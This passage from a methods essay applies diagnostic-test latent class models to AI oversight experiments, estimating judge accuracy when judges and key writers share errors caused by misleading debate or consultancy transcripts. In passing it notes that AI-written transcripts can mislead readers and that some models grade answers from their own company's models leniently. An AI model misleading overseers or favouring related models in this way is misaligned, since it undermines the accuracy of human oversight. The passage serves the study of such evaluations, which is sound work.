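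The function Φ turns any number *x* into a probability, the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below *x*, so Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Each question has its own random effect *s*, which is drawn from the same distribution and is the same for every rater who answers that question. For each rater, *a* sets how often the rater answers positive when *s* is 0, and *b* sets how strongly *s* changes this. Each rater has one pair of *a* and *b* values for questions where the first answer is correct and another pair for questions where the second is.

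This example uses questions where the first answer is correct, so a positive answer is right. The judge has *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1, and the key writer has *a* = 1.47 and *b* = 0.56.

| *s* | Questions with a lower *s* | Judge's accuracy | Key writer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 21% | 64% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 93% |
| 1 | 84% | 99% | 98% |

The judge and the key writer err independently at any given value of *s*, but their errors are correlated across questions because a low *s* makes both more likely to be wrong. They are both wrong on about 40 questions in 1,000, so *c* is 0.02, as in the running example.

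The correlation disappears if either rater's *b* is 0 or if *s* differs between raters on the same question. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) say in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that the code behind an earlier comparison of these models mistakenly let *s* differ in this way.

The judge in the table is right 88% of the time on the median question but only 80% of the time on average. To see why, imagine that the rater adds some private noise to *a* + *bs* and answers positive when the total is above zero. If the noise follows a standard normal curve, this happens with probability Φ(*a* + *bs*), as the model requires. Over all questions, *bs* plus the noise is a normal variable with variance *b*² + 1. Dividing by its standard deviation gives

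average accuracy = Φ(*a* / √(1 + *b*²)).

The judge's average accuracy is Φ(1.2/√2) ≈ Φ(0.85) ≈ 0.80. This is below the median because a high *s* can raise the judge's accuracy by at most 12 points, while a low *s* can lower it by far more.

Oversight experiments report average accuracy because they measure the share of questions a judge gets right. Some diagnostic studies report the median instead. Keddie and colleagues, for example, estimated each test's accuracy for the median person. They used a logistic curve instead of Φ, and the logistic curve has no such simple formula for the average. Comparing one protocol's median with another's average could show an eight-point difference between identical judges.

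In Qu and colleagues' data, five dentists examined the same 3,869 X-rays for tooth decay, much as experts and overseers might read the same transcript. All five reported decay on 100 X-rays. In Beath's reanalysis in *randomLCA*, the basic two-class model, which assumes independence, predicted 58 such X-rays, and the model with a random effect predicted 102. The fifth dentist's estimated sensitivity was 90% for a typical decayed tooth and 86% on average.

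### Does the random effect describe a transcript?

The model fits the dentists' data well, but their *s* probably measures how advanced the decay is. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) calls the random effect the patient's "intensity", which can represent the severity of the illness. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* describes the effect more broadly, as a summary of everything about the patient or the test that the illness does not explain.

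In an oversight experiment with one transcript per question, *s* would likewise include everything the raters' answers to a question have in common. A persuasive falsehood in the transcript, a trick in the wording of the question, and a popular misconception about the topic all lower *s*. A large *b* for both the judge and the key writer therefore shows that they tend to go wrong on the same questions, but not that the transcript misled them.

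Statisticians have let *s* favour either one answer or the correct answer. In Cerullo and colleagues' version, a high *s* makes every test more likely to be positive, for healthy people as well as sick ones. For a transcript, *s* would then measure how strongly the arguments favour the first answer. Keddie and colleagues gave sick and healthy people separate effects and let a high *s* make every test more accurate, so for a transcript it would measure how sound the arguments are.

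The choice does not affect the fit, because each question has only one true answer and the normal curve is symmetric. An analyst can therefore replace *s* with −*s* on all the questions where the second answer is correct and get the same predictions. The direction of *s* becomes meaningful only if the experimenter records which answer each transcript favours.

It does matter whether raters' values of *b* have the same sign. Cerullo and colleagues point out that the usual version of the model requires every *b* to be positive, so every pair of raters must have positively correlated errors. That rules out experts who do better on misleading transcripts than on sound ones. An analyst can allow for such experts by requiring a positive *b* for the judge, which fixes the direction of *s*, and leaving the sign of the key writer's *b* open.

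Analysts often simplify the model further by giving all the dependent raters the same *b*, as Keddie and colleagues, Dendukuri and Joseph, and Beath did in their main examples. This is reasonable for four similar blood tests. For a transcript, it would mean assuming that the arguments affect experts as strongly as novices. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, however, false alarms affected the novices but not the most experienced readers.

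#### The normal curve

A normal curve works well when transcripts vary gradually in quality, and less well when most are sound and a few are badly misleading, as in the running example. The judge with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1 matches that example's average accuracy of 80%. Two such judges who read the same transcripts would both be wrong on 86 questions in 1,000, close to the example's 80.

The two descriptions predict different error rates for a large panel. If 20% of transcripts mislead most of their readers, the panel's majority vote is wrong on 20% of questions. Under the normal model, most judges are wrong only when *s* is below −1.2, which happens on 12% of questions. A team that fitted the normal model to pairs of judges would therefore expect a large panel to be right 88% of the time, when its true accuracy would be 80%.

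Consultancy fits the normal curve especially badly, because the experimenter assigns half the consultants to argue for the wrong answer. Debates may vary more gradually, since both sides have an advocate and the two cases can differ in quality by any amount.

#### Blind raters and several protocols

Keddie and colleagues set *b* = 0 for one of the five tests in their simulation, a bacterial culture whose errors they assumed to be independent of the errors of four blood tests. The same choice is right for a key writer who has not read the transcript only if *s* contains just the effect of the transcript. If *s* also includes the difficulty of the question, this key writer needs a nonzero *b*, and the model then treats the key writer as though the transcript had some influence.

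Comparing protocols causes a similar problem. Suppose one group of judges reads debates, another reads consultancies, and the key writers read only the consultancies. People who read the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes, so all three groups need a nonzero *b*. With a single *s* for each question, the debate judges' errors must then be correlated with the key writers' errors in the model, even though the two groups read different transcripts.

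Beath describes a model with two levels that goes part of the way to solving this. Researchers had recorded coughs, wheezing and skin symptoms in infants up to the age of two. The model gives each infant one random effect for the whole study and a further effect for each period, and replaces *bs* with

*b* × (*λ* + *ℓ* × *τ*),

where *λ* belongs to the infant, *τ* belongs to one period and *ℓ* sets the relative size of the two. An oversight team could let *λ* stand for the difficulty of a question and *τ* for the transcript that one protocol produced. Debate and consultancy would then have separate values of *τ*. However, the same *b* multiplies both effects, so a rater whom the transcript cannot influence would also be unaffected by difficulty. A blind key writer needs two separate coefficients, with only the one for the transcript set to zero.

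### A covariance for each pair of raters

Vacek's 1985 model avoids the question of what *s* means by adding the dependence directly. For two tests on people who have the disease,

P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance.

People without the disease have a separate covariance. In an oversight experiment with randomised positions and unbiased raters, both covariances equal the shared-error covariance *c*.

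This is the most transparent of the models. It needs no assumption about normal curves or types of transcript, and an analyst can enter a plausible range for *c* and see how much the judge's estimated accuracy changes. Dendukuri and Joseph recommend it for this kind of sensitivity analysis when nobody knows how strong the dependence is. They allow the covariance to range only from zero to its maximum, because dependence in medicine is usually positive. For transcripts, it would be safer to allow negative values as well.

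Because *c* combines every cause of shared errors, it does not show how much of the dependence the experimenters could remove by keeping the transcript from the key writer.

Pairwise covariances are also not enough to describe the errors of three raters. Suppose two judges and a key writer read the same transcripts in the running example. All three are wrong on 22 questions in 1,000, nearly always because the transcript was misleading. If their errors were independent, the number would be 4. A model with only the three pairwise covariances predicts 16.

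*Modeling conditional dependence among multiple diagnostic tests* (Wang, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2017) adds the missing terms for groups of three or more tests. Three tests then need four dependence terms for each true state, and five tests need 26. The full model for three tests has 15 unknowns, but the data supply only seven independent frequencies, so the analyst needs outside information about at least eight of the unknowns.

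### Easy questions or misleading transcripts

Another approach divides the questions into a few types and assumes independence within each type. Paul Albert and Lori Dodd proposed a finite mixture of this kind in 2004. In their model, some people are so clearly sick or healthy that every test gets them right, and the tests err independently on everyone else. Mark Espeland and Stanley Handelman had introduced a similar idea in 1989, with extra classes for unequivocally positive and negative cases. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, treat Albert and Dodd's finite mixture as one of the two basic extensions of the latent class model, alongside Qu and colleagues' random effect.

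The direct translation is a mixture of easy and uncertain questions, which can reproduce the running example without any misleading transcripts. Suppose half the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right. On the other half, the judge is right 60% of the time and the key writer 80%, independently of each other. Overall, the judge is right 80% of the time and the key writer 90%. Both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, or 40 in 1,000, the same as when one transcript in five is misleading.

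A second judge who reads the same transcripts would not reveal which story is true. The two judges would also agree with each other equally often under both stories. With two possible answers, the three pairwise agreement rates determine how often all three raters agree, so that rate would be the same too. The number of questions on which all three are wrong differs (16 in 1,000 with easy questions and 22 with misleading transcripts), but counting those questions would require knowing the right answers.

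For transcripts, the two types should be sound and misleading, and each rater should have a separate accuracy on each type. These assumptions gave *c* = *m*(1 − *m*)Δ*j*Δ*e*. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* derives a similar product for two tests and a hidden characteristic that divides patients into two groups. It also compares hidden characteristics that have two values, have three values, or follow a uniform or normal distribution. The largest possible covariance came from a two-valued characteristic with a very strong effect on both tests, so a mixture of two types can represent even extreme dependence.

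This version requires estimating the share of misleading transcripts and one additional accuracy for each rater. It still cannot separate the effect of a misleading transcript from that of a misleading question if every rater sees both. It also treats all misleading transcripts as equally misleading, although one may contain a small omission and another a fabricated proof. An analyst could add more types or a small random effect within each type, but would then have to estimate more unknowns.

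### Correlated hidden scores

The private-noise picture of a rater leads to a more flexible model. In a multivariate probit model, each rater forms a hidden score for each question and answers positive if the score is above zero. The scores follow normal curves, and any two raters' scores can have any correlation that is consistent with the others. Qu and colleagues' model is a special case in which the correlation between raters 1 and 2 must be

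*b*₁*b*₂ / √((1 + *b*₁²)(1 + *b*₂²)).

For the judge and key writer in the earlier table, this is 0.35. It is larger than the correlation of 0.17 between their actual errors because turning a score into a yes-or-no answer discards information. An analyst who read 0.35 as the correlation between errors would overestimate *c* by about a factor of two.

The special case is too rigid for raters who have read different transcripts. Suppose that two judges read one set of transcripts and two key writers read another. Scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, but only 0.1 between any judge and any key writer. With a single random effect, the product of the two within-pair correlations must equal the product of two between-pair correlations. Here the products are 0.25 and 0.01, so no set of *b* values can fit. Cerullo and colleagues studied similarly uneven patterns and found that the random-effects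 model sometimes did worse than assuming independence, which is one reason they prefer the multivariate probit.

The full model can easily represent this experiment. Analysts can also set chosen correlations to zero, as Cerullo, Jones and colleagues (2021) explain in *Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests with an imperfect gold standard*. An oversight team might do this for a blind key writer and a judge if it had reason to think that question difficulty and shared schooling were unimportant. The model also allows negative correlations, so it can include experts who resist misleading arguments.

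A correlation between hidden scores doesn't show its cause, and the probit model assumes that the scores are normally distributed. If each transcript is in fact either sound or misleading, a probit model with the right correlation for every pair of judges will still overestimate how well large panels perform. The number of correlations also grows quickly, from three with three judges to ten with five, and the correlations may differ depending on which answer is true.

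A related model links the votes directly. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give each pair of AI judges a coupling, which can depend on the true answer and makes the pair more or less likely to agree than their individual tendencies would suggest. They prove that a method that assumes independence can keep making errors at a constant rate however many judges it combines, even if every judge is better than chance, because it treats agreement on a wrong answer as strong evidence.

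Judges who had all read the same misleading transcript would agree in that way. The couplings would capture it, but they would look much the same if the judges had copied one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues also show that a weak hidden factor shared by all judges produces nearly the same votes as a simple pattern of couplings.

### A variable for the answer the transcript favours

Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang's *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables* starts from what each test detects. In its example, chlamydia, some tests detect the bacterium's DNA, while a culture detects living bacteria. A person may have one without the other, for instance if DNA remains after the infection has cleared. The model therefore has several unobserved variables, such as the presence of DNA, and each is an imperfect sign of the true infection. Two DNA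 tests can be wrong together because both correctly detect DNA in someone who is no longer infected.

Judges and key writers who read a transcript may be in the same position as the two DNA tests. Both may correctly identify which side has the better arguments, yet reach the wrong answer because those arguments support it. An adapted model would include an unobserved variable for the answer that the transcript favours, which matches the true answer unless the transcript is misleading.

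The original structure needs one change because an expert can know the right answer without learning it from the transcript, whereas a DNA test responds to infection only through DNA. The model must therefore let exposed raters respond to both the true answer and the answer the transcript favours, while blind raters respond only to the true answer. The table applies this to the running example and adds a blind key writer who is right 90% of the time.

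| True answer | Transcript favours | Share of questions | Judge picks first | Exposed key writer picks first | Blind key writer picks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 40% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| First | Second | 10% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Second | First | 10% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second | Second | 40% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Whichever answer is true, a transcript that favours the first answer makes the judge 50 percentage points more likely to pick it, and the exposed key writer 25 points more likely. These increases are Δ*j* and Δ*e* in the earlier formula. If a reader accepts the transcript's answer on a share *f* of questions and otherwise decides by other means, which lead to the right answer with probability *g*, the reader's accuracy is *f* + (1 − *f*)*g* on sound transcripts and (1 − *f*)*g* on misleading ones. The difference is *f*. Under this model, the judge in the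 table follows the transcript half of the time and the key writer a quarter of the time, so the covariance *c* is *m*(1 − *m*) times the product of these two shares.

A reader who does better on misleading transcripts would need a negative *f*, but a share cannot be negative. The analyst can then keep the two accuracies from the table and drop the interpretation of *f* as a share.

#### Telling the transcript's answer from the true answer

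When a model has two unobserved variables, the analyst has to decide which one represents the truth. In the running example, the judge picks the true answer 80% of the time, but picks the answer the transcript favours 84% of the time (90% for sound transcripts and 60% for misleading ones). An analyst who fits a model only to such judges could easily mistake the transcript's answer for the true one.

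*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for panels of AI judges. In one version of the model, the judges' scores depend on two unobserved yes-or-no variables, the true quality of an answer and a confounder such as the judges' shared preference for long answers. The method divides the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once both variables are fixed, then uses the pattern of scores across the groups to estimate how judges behave under each of the four combinations of the variables. On 12 benchmarks, the *CARE* methods reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

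The scores alone do not show which variable is quality. For continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues' main rule is to choose the factor that explains the most shared variation among judges, which assumes that quality affects judges more strongly and more widely than a confounder. Transcripts may violate this assumption, as the 84% and 80% figures show. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify quality. In an oversight experiment, the people who rate those examples should not have read the transcripts, or their ratings may also point to the wrong variable.

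A blind expert makes the two variables easier to tell apart. The blind key writer in the table picks the true answer 90% of the time and the transcript's answer only 74% of the time. Beath's analysis of the dentists shows why such outside knowledge is valuable. The best-fitting model, by a standard measure that penalises complexity, placed every tooth on one continuous scale, with a different threshold for each dentist, rather than dividing the teeth into decayed and healthy groups. Transcripts could similarly fall on a single scale, from strong arguments for one answer to strong arguments for the other, and the fit would not show which answer was true.

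In consultancy, the experimenter assigns the answer that the consultant argues for, and so has a good idea of which answer the transcript favours. The transcript can still favour the other answer, as it may have when the consultant called the case about Pashkov a "tough sell". In debate, both answers have an advocate, so the favoured answer is unobserved unless someone rates the arguments.

### Representing the transcript and estimating its effect

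Of these structures, the variable for the transcript's answer is the closest to what happens when people read the same arguments. Mathematically it is a mixture of sound and misleading transcripts, but it also specifies which raters can respond to which transcript. It still needs a separate effect for the difficulty of the question. Let *w* be 1 if the transcript favours the wrong answer and 0 if it favours the right one, and let *q* be a normal random effect for difficulty. Then

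P(right) = Φ(*a* − *b* × *w* − *d* × *q*),

where *b* measures how much a misleading transcript affects the rater and *d* measures how much difficulty does. With *d* = 0, values of *a* = 1.28 and *b* = 1.53 give the judge's accuracies of 90% and 40%. A blind key writer has *b* = 0 but can have any *d*. Debate and consultancy each have their own *w*, and these can be correlated if the same AI model tends to repeat a falsehood. Misleading transcripts may also be more common on hard questions, in which case the share *m* should rise with *q*.

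*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises researchers to specify the pattern of dependence in advance, ideally from knowledge of how the tests work. Oversight researchers are unusually well placed to do this because they can record exactly who read which transcript. However, these records only identify the people for whom *b* must be zero, and researchers still have to find its value for everyone else.

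The next table shows how many parameters each model adds to the raters' average accuracies. The counts apply when every rater has read the same transcript and the parameter values are the same whichever answer is true.

| Model | Added for three raters | Added for five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and uncertain questions | 1 | 1 |
| One random effect | 3 | 5 |
| Multivariate probit | 3 | 10 |
| Sound and misleading transcripts | 4 | 6 |
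| All covariances | 4 | 26 |
| Transcript's answer plus difficulty | 7 | 11 |

The most realistic model is therefore among the most demanding, and its values could be wrong even if it fit the data well. The 40 shared errors in the running example can come from a normal random effect, easy questions or misleading transcripts. Hiding the transcripts from the key writers would be certain to help only if the errors came from misleading transcripts.

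Dendukuri and Joseph show how much the choice can matter in real data. They analyzed results from two tests for an intestinal worm, given to 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada. A quarter tested positive on the stool examination and 77% on the blood test. With similar prior beliefs about the tests' accuracy, the estimated share of infected people was 76% if the tests were independent, 82% with a random effect and 85% with covariance terms. When Dendukuri and Joseph set the dependence to its largest possible value, the last two estimates rose to 95% and 91%. They warn that such prior assumptions would still influence the estimates even with an infinite number of patients.

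## What agreement data can and cannot identify

A quantity is identified if only one value of it fits the distribution of the data. If more than one value fits, a larger sample cannot show which is correct. The two tests on the Cambodian refugees did not identify the share of infected people. Adding raters can help, but how much depends on what the analyst assumes about their shared errors.

### Counting frequencies and unknowns

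*K* raters who each choose between two answers can produce 2^*K* patterns of answers. The pattern frequencies add up to one, so 2^*K* − 1 of them are free to vary. The two-class model with independent errors has 2*K* + 1 unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater, and the share of questions where the first answer is correct. Letting one pair of raters make dependent errors adds two unknowns, a covariance for each true answer.

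| Raters | Free frequencies | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, one dependent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 13 |

With three raters, there are seven frequencies, and the independent model has seven unknowns. Adding two covariances raises the number of unknowns to nine, so many different sets of accuracies fit the data equally well. With four raters, there are enough frequencies for both covariances.

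When positions are randomised and raters are unbiased, there are fewer free frequencies and fewer unknowns. Reversing every answer in a pattern leaves its frequency unchanged, so *K* raters give only 2^(*K*−1) − 1 free frequencies. The unknowns are one accuracy for each rater and one covariance *c* for each dependent pair. With a single dependent pair, three raters give four unknowns and three free frequencies, while four raters give five unknowns and seven free frequencies.

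Having enough frequencies is still no guarantee. Suppose two judges read the same transcripts, while two blind key writers learned from the same textbooks. Errors may be correlated within each pair but not between the pairs, so there are six unknowns (four accuracies and two covariances) for seven frequencies. The judges agree with each other on 82% of questions, the key writers also agree with each other on 82%, and each judge agrees with each key writer on 74%. Two explanations fit every frequency exactly:

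- The judges are 80% accurate with a covariance of 0.07, and the key writers are 90% accurate with independent errors.
- The judges are 90% accurate with independent errors, and the key writers are 80% accurate with a covariance of 0.07.

The data would look the same if the two pairs were swapped, so no analysis of them can show which pair is accurate. A range of intermediate explanations fits the data equally well.

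*On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (2020) proves a related result for estimating the size of a population from overlapping lists of people. A model with three hidden classes and five lists has 17 unknowns and 30 free frequencies, but it is not identifiable, because the number of lists must be at least twice the number of classes. The threshold would differ in an oversight experiment, which has no equivalent of the people missing from every list. But an analyst who adds question types to represent misleading transcripts could also end up with a model that is not identifiable, even if it has fewer unknowns than free frequencies.

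A model that is identified in theory can also be almost useless in practice, because very different estimates fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Berzofsky and Biemer call this "weak identifiability" and name dependence that the model ignores as an important cause.

### A formula for three raters

Three raters with independent errors are enough when positions are random and nobody has a position bias. Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for their accuracies and *A*₁₂ for the rate at which the first two agree. The earlier agreement formula gives

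*A*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Doubling this and subtracting one turns it into a product:

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

The quantity 2*p* − 1 is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying the two equations that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other raters' accuracies:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1).

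The analyst takes the positive square root, which assumes that rater 1 does better than chance. Swapping the subscripts gives the other two accuracies.

Now let rater 1 be an exposed judge who is right 80% of the time, rater 2 an exposed key writer who is right 90% of the time, and rater 3 a blind rater who is right 75% of the time. The blind rater's errors are independent of the others' errors, so *A*₁₃ = 0.65 and *A*₂₃ = 0.70. The judge and the key writer share a covariance of 0.02, which raises *A*₁₂ from 0.74 to 0.78. For the judge, the formula gives

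(2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.56 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.42,

so the estimate of *p*₁ is 0.824.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed judge | 80% | 82.4% |
| Exposed key writer | 90% | 93.2% |
| Blind rater | 75% | 73.1% |

The model overestimates the accuracy of both people who read the transcript and underestimates the accuracy of the one who did not. It still fits the data perfectly, because its three estimates reproduce all three agreement rates, and those rates determine the frequency of every pattern of agreement. No test of fit could therefore reveal a problem.

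The covariance multiplies each exposed rater's 2*p* − 1 by

√(1 + 4*c* / ((2*j* − 1)(2*e* − 1))),

which is 1.08 here, and divides the blind rater's by the same factor. The blind rater's accuracy does not appear in this factor, so finding a better blind rater would not make the exposed raters' estimates any less biased. With *c* = 0.05, the estimates would be 85.7%, 97.6% and 71.0%. Only above about 0.068 would the key writer's estimate pass 100% and show that something was wrong.

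The three-rater formula's estimate of the judge's accuracy, 82.4%, is closer to the truth than the 85% obtained by correcting raw agreement for a known key accuracy of 90%. That correction attributes all the extra agreement to the judge, whereas the three-rater formula divides it between the judge and the key writer. But the three-rater estimate is also noisier. With 500 questions, its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, roughly the size of its bias. A larger experiment would narrow the interval around 82.4% without removing the bias.

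#### When the blind rater is not independent

The example optimistically assumes that the blind rater's errors are uncorrelated with the others' errors. If hard questions gave every pair of raters an error covariance of 0.02, the estimates would be 83.3%, 92.1% and 78.5%, all too high.

Using a language model as the blind rater does not solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model marking other models' answers overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Some models were especially lenient with others from the same company.

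### Hearing tests with a known truth

*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derived a general version of the three-rater formula that allows any share of sick people and separate sensitivities and specificities. Pepe and Janes applied it to three hearing tests on 666 subjects. They had a gold standard for these subjects, so they could compare the model's estimates with the tests' true performance.

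| Test | Sensitivity, estimated | Sensitivity, true | Specificity, estimated | Specificity, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 63% | 87% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 69% | 46% |

The first test was correct for 63% of subjects, but the model's estimates imply 85%. The model also estimated that 54% of subjects had impaired hearing, when 42% did. For the 207 subjects who tested positive three times, it estimated a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired.

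The tests' errors were positively correlated, but the model assumes that tests agree only because they are tracking the truth, so it counts a shared mistake as three accurate results. This is the same error as in the example with the judge and key writer, but much larger, because all three tests were dependent and none was very accurate.

Pepe and Janes point out that with three tests, the data cannot show whether the independence assumption holds. In their working paper, they strongly caution against using the method in that case. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they state that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. They ask analysts to justify their assumptions with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests produce their results.

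### Can a fourth rater reveal the problem?

With four or more raters, the independent model has fewer unknowns than frequencies, so the data can contradict it. With *K* raters, there are 2^*K* − 2*K* − 2 spare frequencies, or six when *K* = 4. Egami and Shin (2026) use these in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* to test independence among AI systems that label text.

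Such a test can show that the model is wrong, but not that it is right. Suppose judges respond only to the transcript. Each picks the answer it favours 90% of the time, independently of the others, and one transcript in five favours the wrong answer. Each judge is then right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). However many judges there are, the independent model fits their answers perfectly but estimates their accuracy at 90%, because it measures how often they pick the answer the transcript favours, whether or not that answer is correct.

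Egami and Shin relax the assumption by requiring errors to be independent only among texts with similar observed features, such as length, style or estimated difficulty. This can account for errors that judges share because a question is visibly hard. It is less promising for misleading transcripts, because a feature that reliably identified them would make much of the judge's work unnecessary.

#### Finding the dependent pair

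Analysts often try to locate dependence by fitting the independent model and looking for the pair of tests it describes worst. A residual correlation plot shows the difference between the observed correlation and the model's prediction for each pair. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones examined this practice by simulating four tests in which only tests 1 and 2 were dependent, and only among the sick. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of accuracy, disease prevalence, dependence and sample size.

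The plots flagged the dependent pair 12.1% of the time and tests 3 and 4, which were independent, 64.9% of the time. Stronger dependence made the plots less likely to flag the dependent pair.

One of the simulated cases shows why. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so each pair would have agreed 82% of the time if all errors were independent. Dependence between tests 1 and 2 raised their agreement to 87%. The model matched this almost exactly, at 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. To keep the other agreement rates about right, it then had to underestimate the accuracy of tests 3 and 4. The misfit therefore appeared between these two independent tests, which the model predicted would agree only 79% of the time instead of 82%.

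If tests 1 and 2 are an exposed judge and an exposed key writer, and tests 3 and 4 are blind experts, the plot would wrongly suggest that the blind experts' errors are dependent. An analyst who then added a covariance for the blind experts would still not have modeled the real dependence between the judge and the key writer.

The plots did work in some cases where tests 3 and 4 were far more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but in those cases the independent model's estimates were already nearly unbiased. The accurate pair had the highest agreement rate, so the model fit that pair correctly and the misfit appeared where it should. An experiment with two weak judges and two strong blind experts might be similar.

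Across all the simulations, the model overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time, and only about 5% in simulations with 5,000 patients.

Readers of published studies often could not judge such problems. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a review of 64 studies, found that most assumed independence and that some gave no information for checking the model.

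### Different dependence models, different accuracies

An analyst who instead fits several dependence models and keeps the best may still choose the wrong one. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimated accuracies, and that with few tests, comparisons of fit may not distinguish the right form from the wrong one. Its asymptotic results show that the problem is general and not limited to small samples. According to Pepe and Janes, Albert and Dodd obtained widely varying accuracies by fitting different dependence models to the same data.

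Adding raters only gradually makes it easier to identify how their errors depend on each other. *Latent Class Analysis*, which examines tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Few oversight experiments could afford even ten separate experts and judges for each question.

Keddie and colleagues give an example from 320 patients in Thailand with fever and possible melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Each patient had four blood tests and a bacterial culture. The culture's estimated sensitivity was 60% in a model that allowed the blood tests to be dependent among infected patients, 74% in one that allowed dependence among uninfected patients, and 67% in one that allowed it in both groups. The third model predicted the data best, but the other two did almost as well.

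#### The case for modelling dependence anyway

Keddie and colleagues nonetheless recommend modelling dependence between tests among infected people, even when researchers are unsure it exists. When the blood tests in their simulations were dependent among infected people and the model ignored this, the 95% interval for the independent culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of datasets. Including the dependence raised this to 97%. Ignoring the blood tests' shared errors had distorted the estimate for the culture, as happened with the blind rater in the three-rater example.

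Including dependence that did not exist reduced precision by no more than 2%. However, a more general model, with dependence among both infected and uninfected people, gave less precise estimates for the culture and failed convergence checks in 3% to 13% of datasets. Assuming independence was much better than treating the culture as perfect, which produced no intervals for the blood tests' specificity that contained the true value.

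This is a good argument for an experiment under similarly favourable conditions. The analysts knew that the independent test was the culture, which detects bacteria, whereas the four blood tests detect the body's response to them. The analysts assumed that the random effect influenced all four blood tests equally, and they generated the data from the same kind of model they later fitted. Their prior also favoured high specificity for the culture.

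A blind expert is the closest equivalent of the culture, but the expert answers the same question as everyone else and may share their training. The other assumptions are also doubtful, because a transcript probably affects novices and experts differently and its effect may not be normally distributed. Modeling dependence is still sensible in an oversight experiment, but the estimates should be reported alongside those from other plausible dependence models.

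### Limits that need no dependence model

Some conclusions hold whatever the dependence. On questions where the key is right, agreeing with the key and being right are the same thing. On questions where it is wrong, they are opposites. Raw agreement can therefore differ from the judge's true accuracy by at most the key's error rate:

*A* − (1 − *e*) ≤ *j* ≤ *A* + (1 − *e*).

With *A* = 0.78 and *e* = 0.90, the judge's accuracy is between 68% and 88%. It is 68% if the judge shares all of the key's errors and 88% if the judge shares none. An analyst who rules out negative dependence can lower the upper limit to 85%, the ordinary corrected score. The limits of 68% and 88% also hold if the key is more than 90% accurate.

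Comparisons between protocols are twice as uncertain as a single protocol's accuracy, because the key's errors can raise one group of judges' measured accuracy and lower the other's. With a 90% accurate key, a raw lead of 10 points is compatible with a true difference from −10 to +30 points. The direction of a lead is certain only if the lead exceeds twice the key's error rate, which is 20 points for this key and 6 points for a 97% accurate key.

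Statisticians call this approach partial identification, because the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) applies it to diagnostic tests instead of assuming, as is common, that the reference standard is perfect. Calculating the range still requires knowledge of the reference's accuracy. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes the assumption that this accuracy is known as most appealing when a separate study has checked the reference against a perfect test that is unsuitable for routine use, such as post-mortem examination for Alzheimer's disease.

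Without any information about *e*, an agreement rate of 78% establishes very little. The judge could be perfect and the key 78% accurate, or the reverse. Both could also be right only half the time but agree more often because they follow the same uninformative arguments.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a more general result for panels of language models that classify items as positive or negative. Without any limit on how the models' errors can depend on one another, the panel's answers are compatible with any share of truly positive items from 0% to 100%. This is because the answers might have the same distribution whether an item is positive or negative, and would then carry no information about the truth. The range stays the same even if we assume that positive items receive at least as many positive answers as negative items, because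 the two distributions could still be equal.

Outside evidence about accuracy helps narrow the range. In an application to toxic language, Chen and colleagues roughly halved its width by using separate accuracy figures for three models and tracking which model gave which answer, instead of only counting votes. An oversight team should likewise keep each rater's answers separate and record what each rater read.

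### Choosing a range for the shared errors

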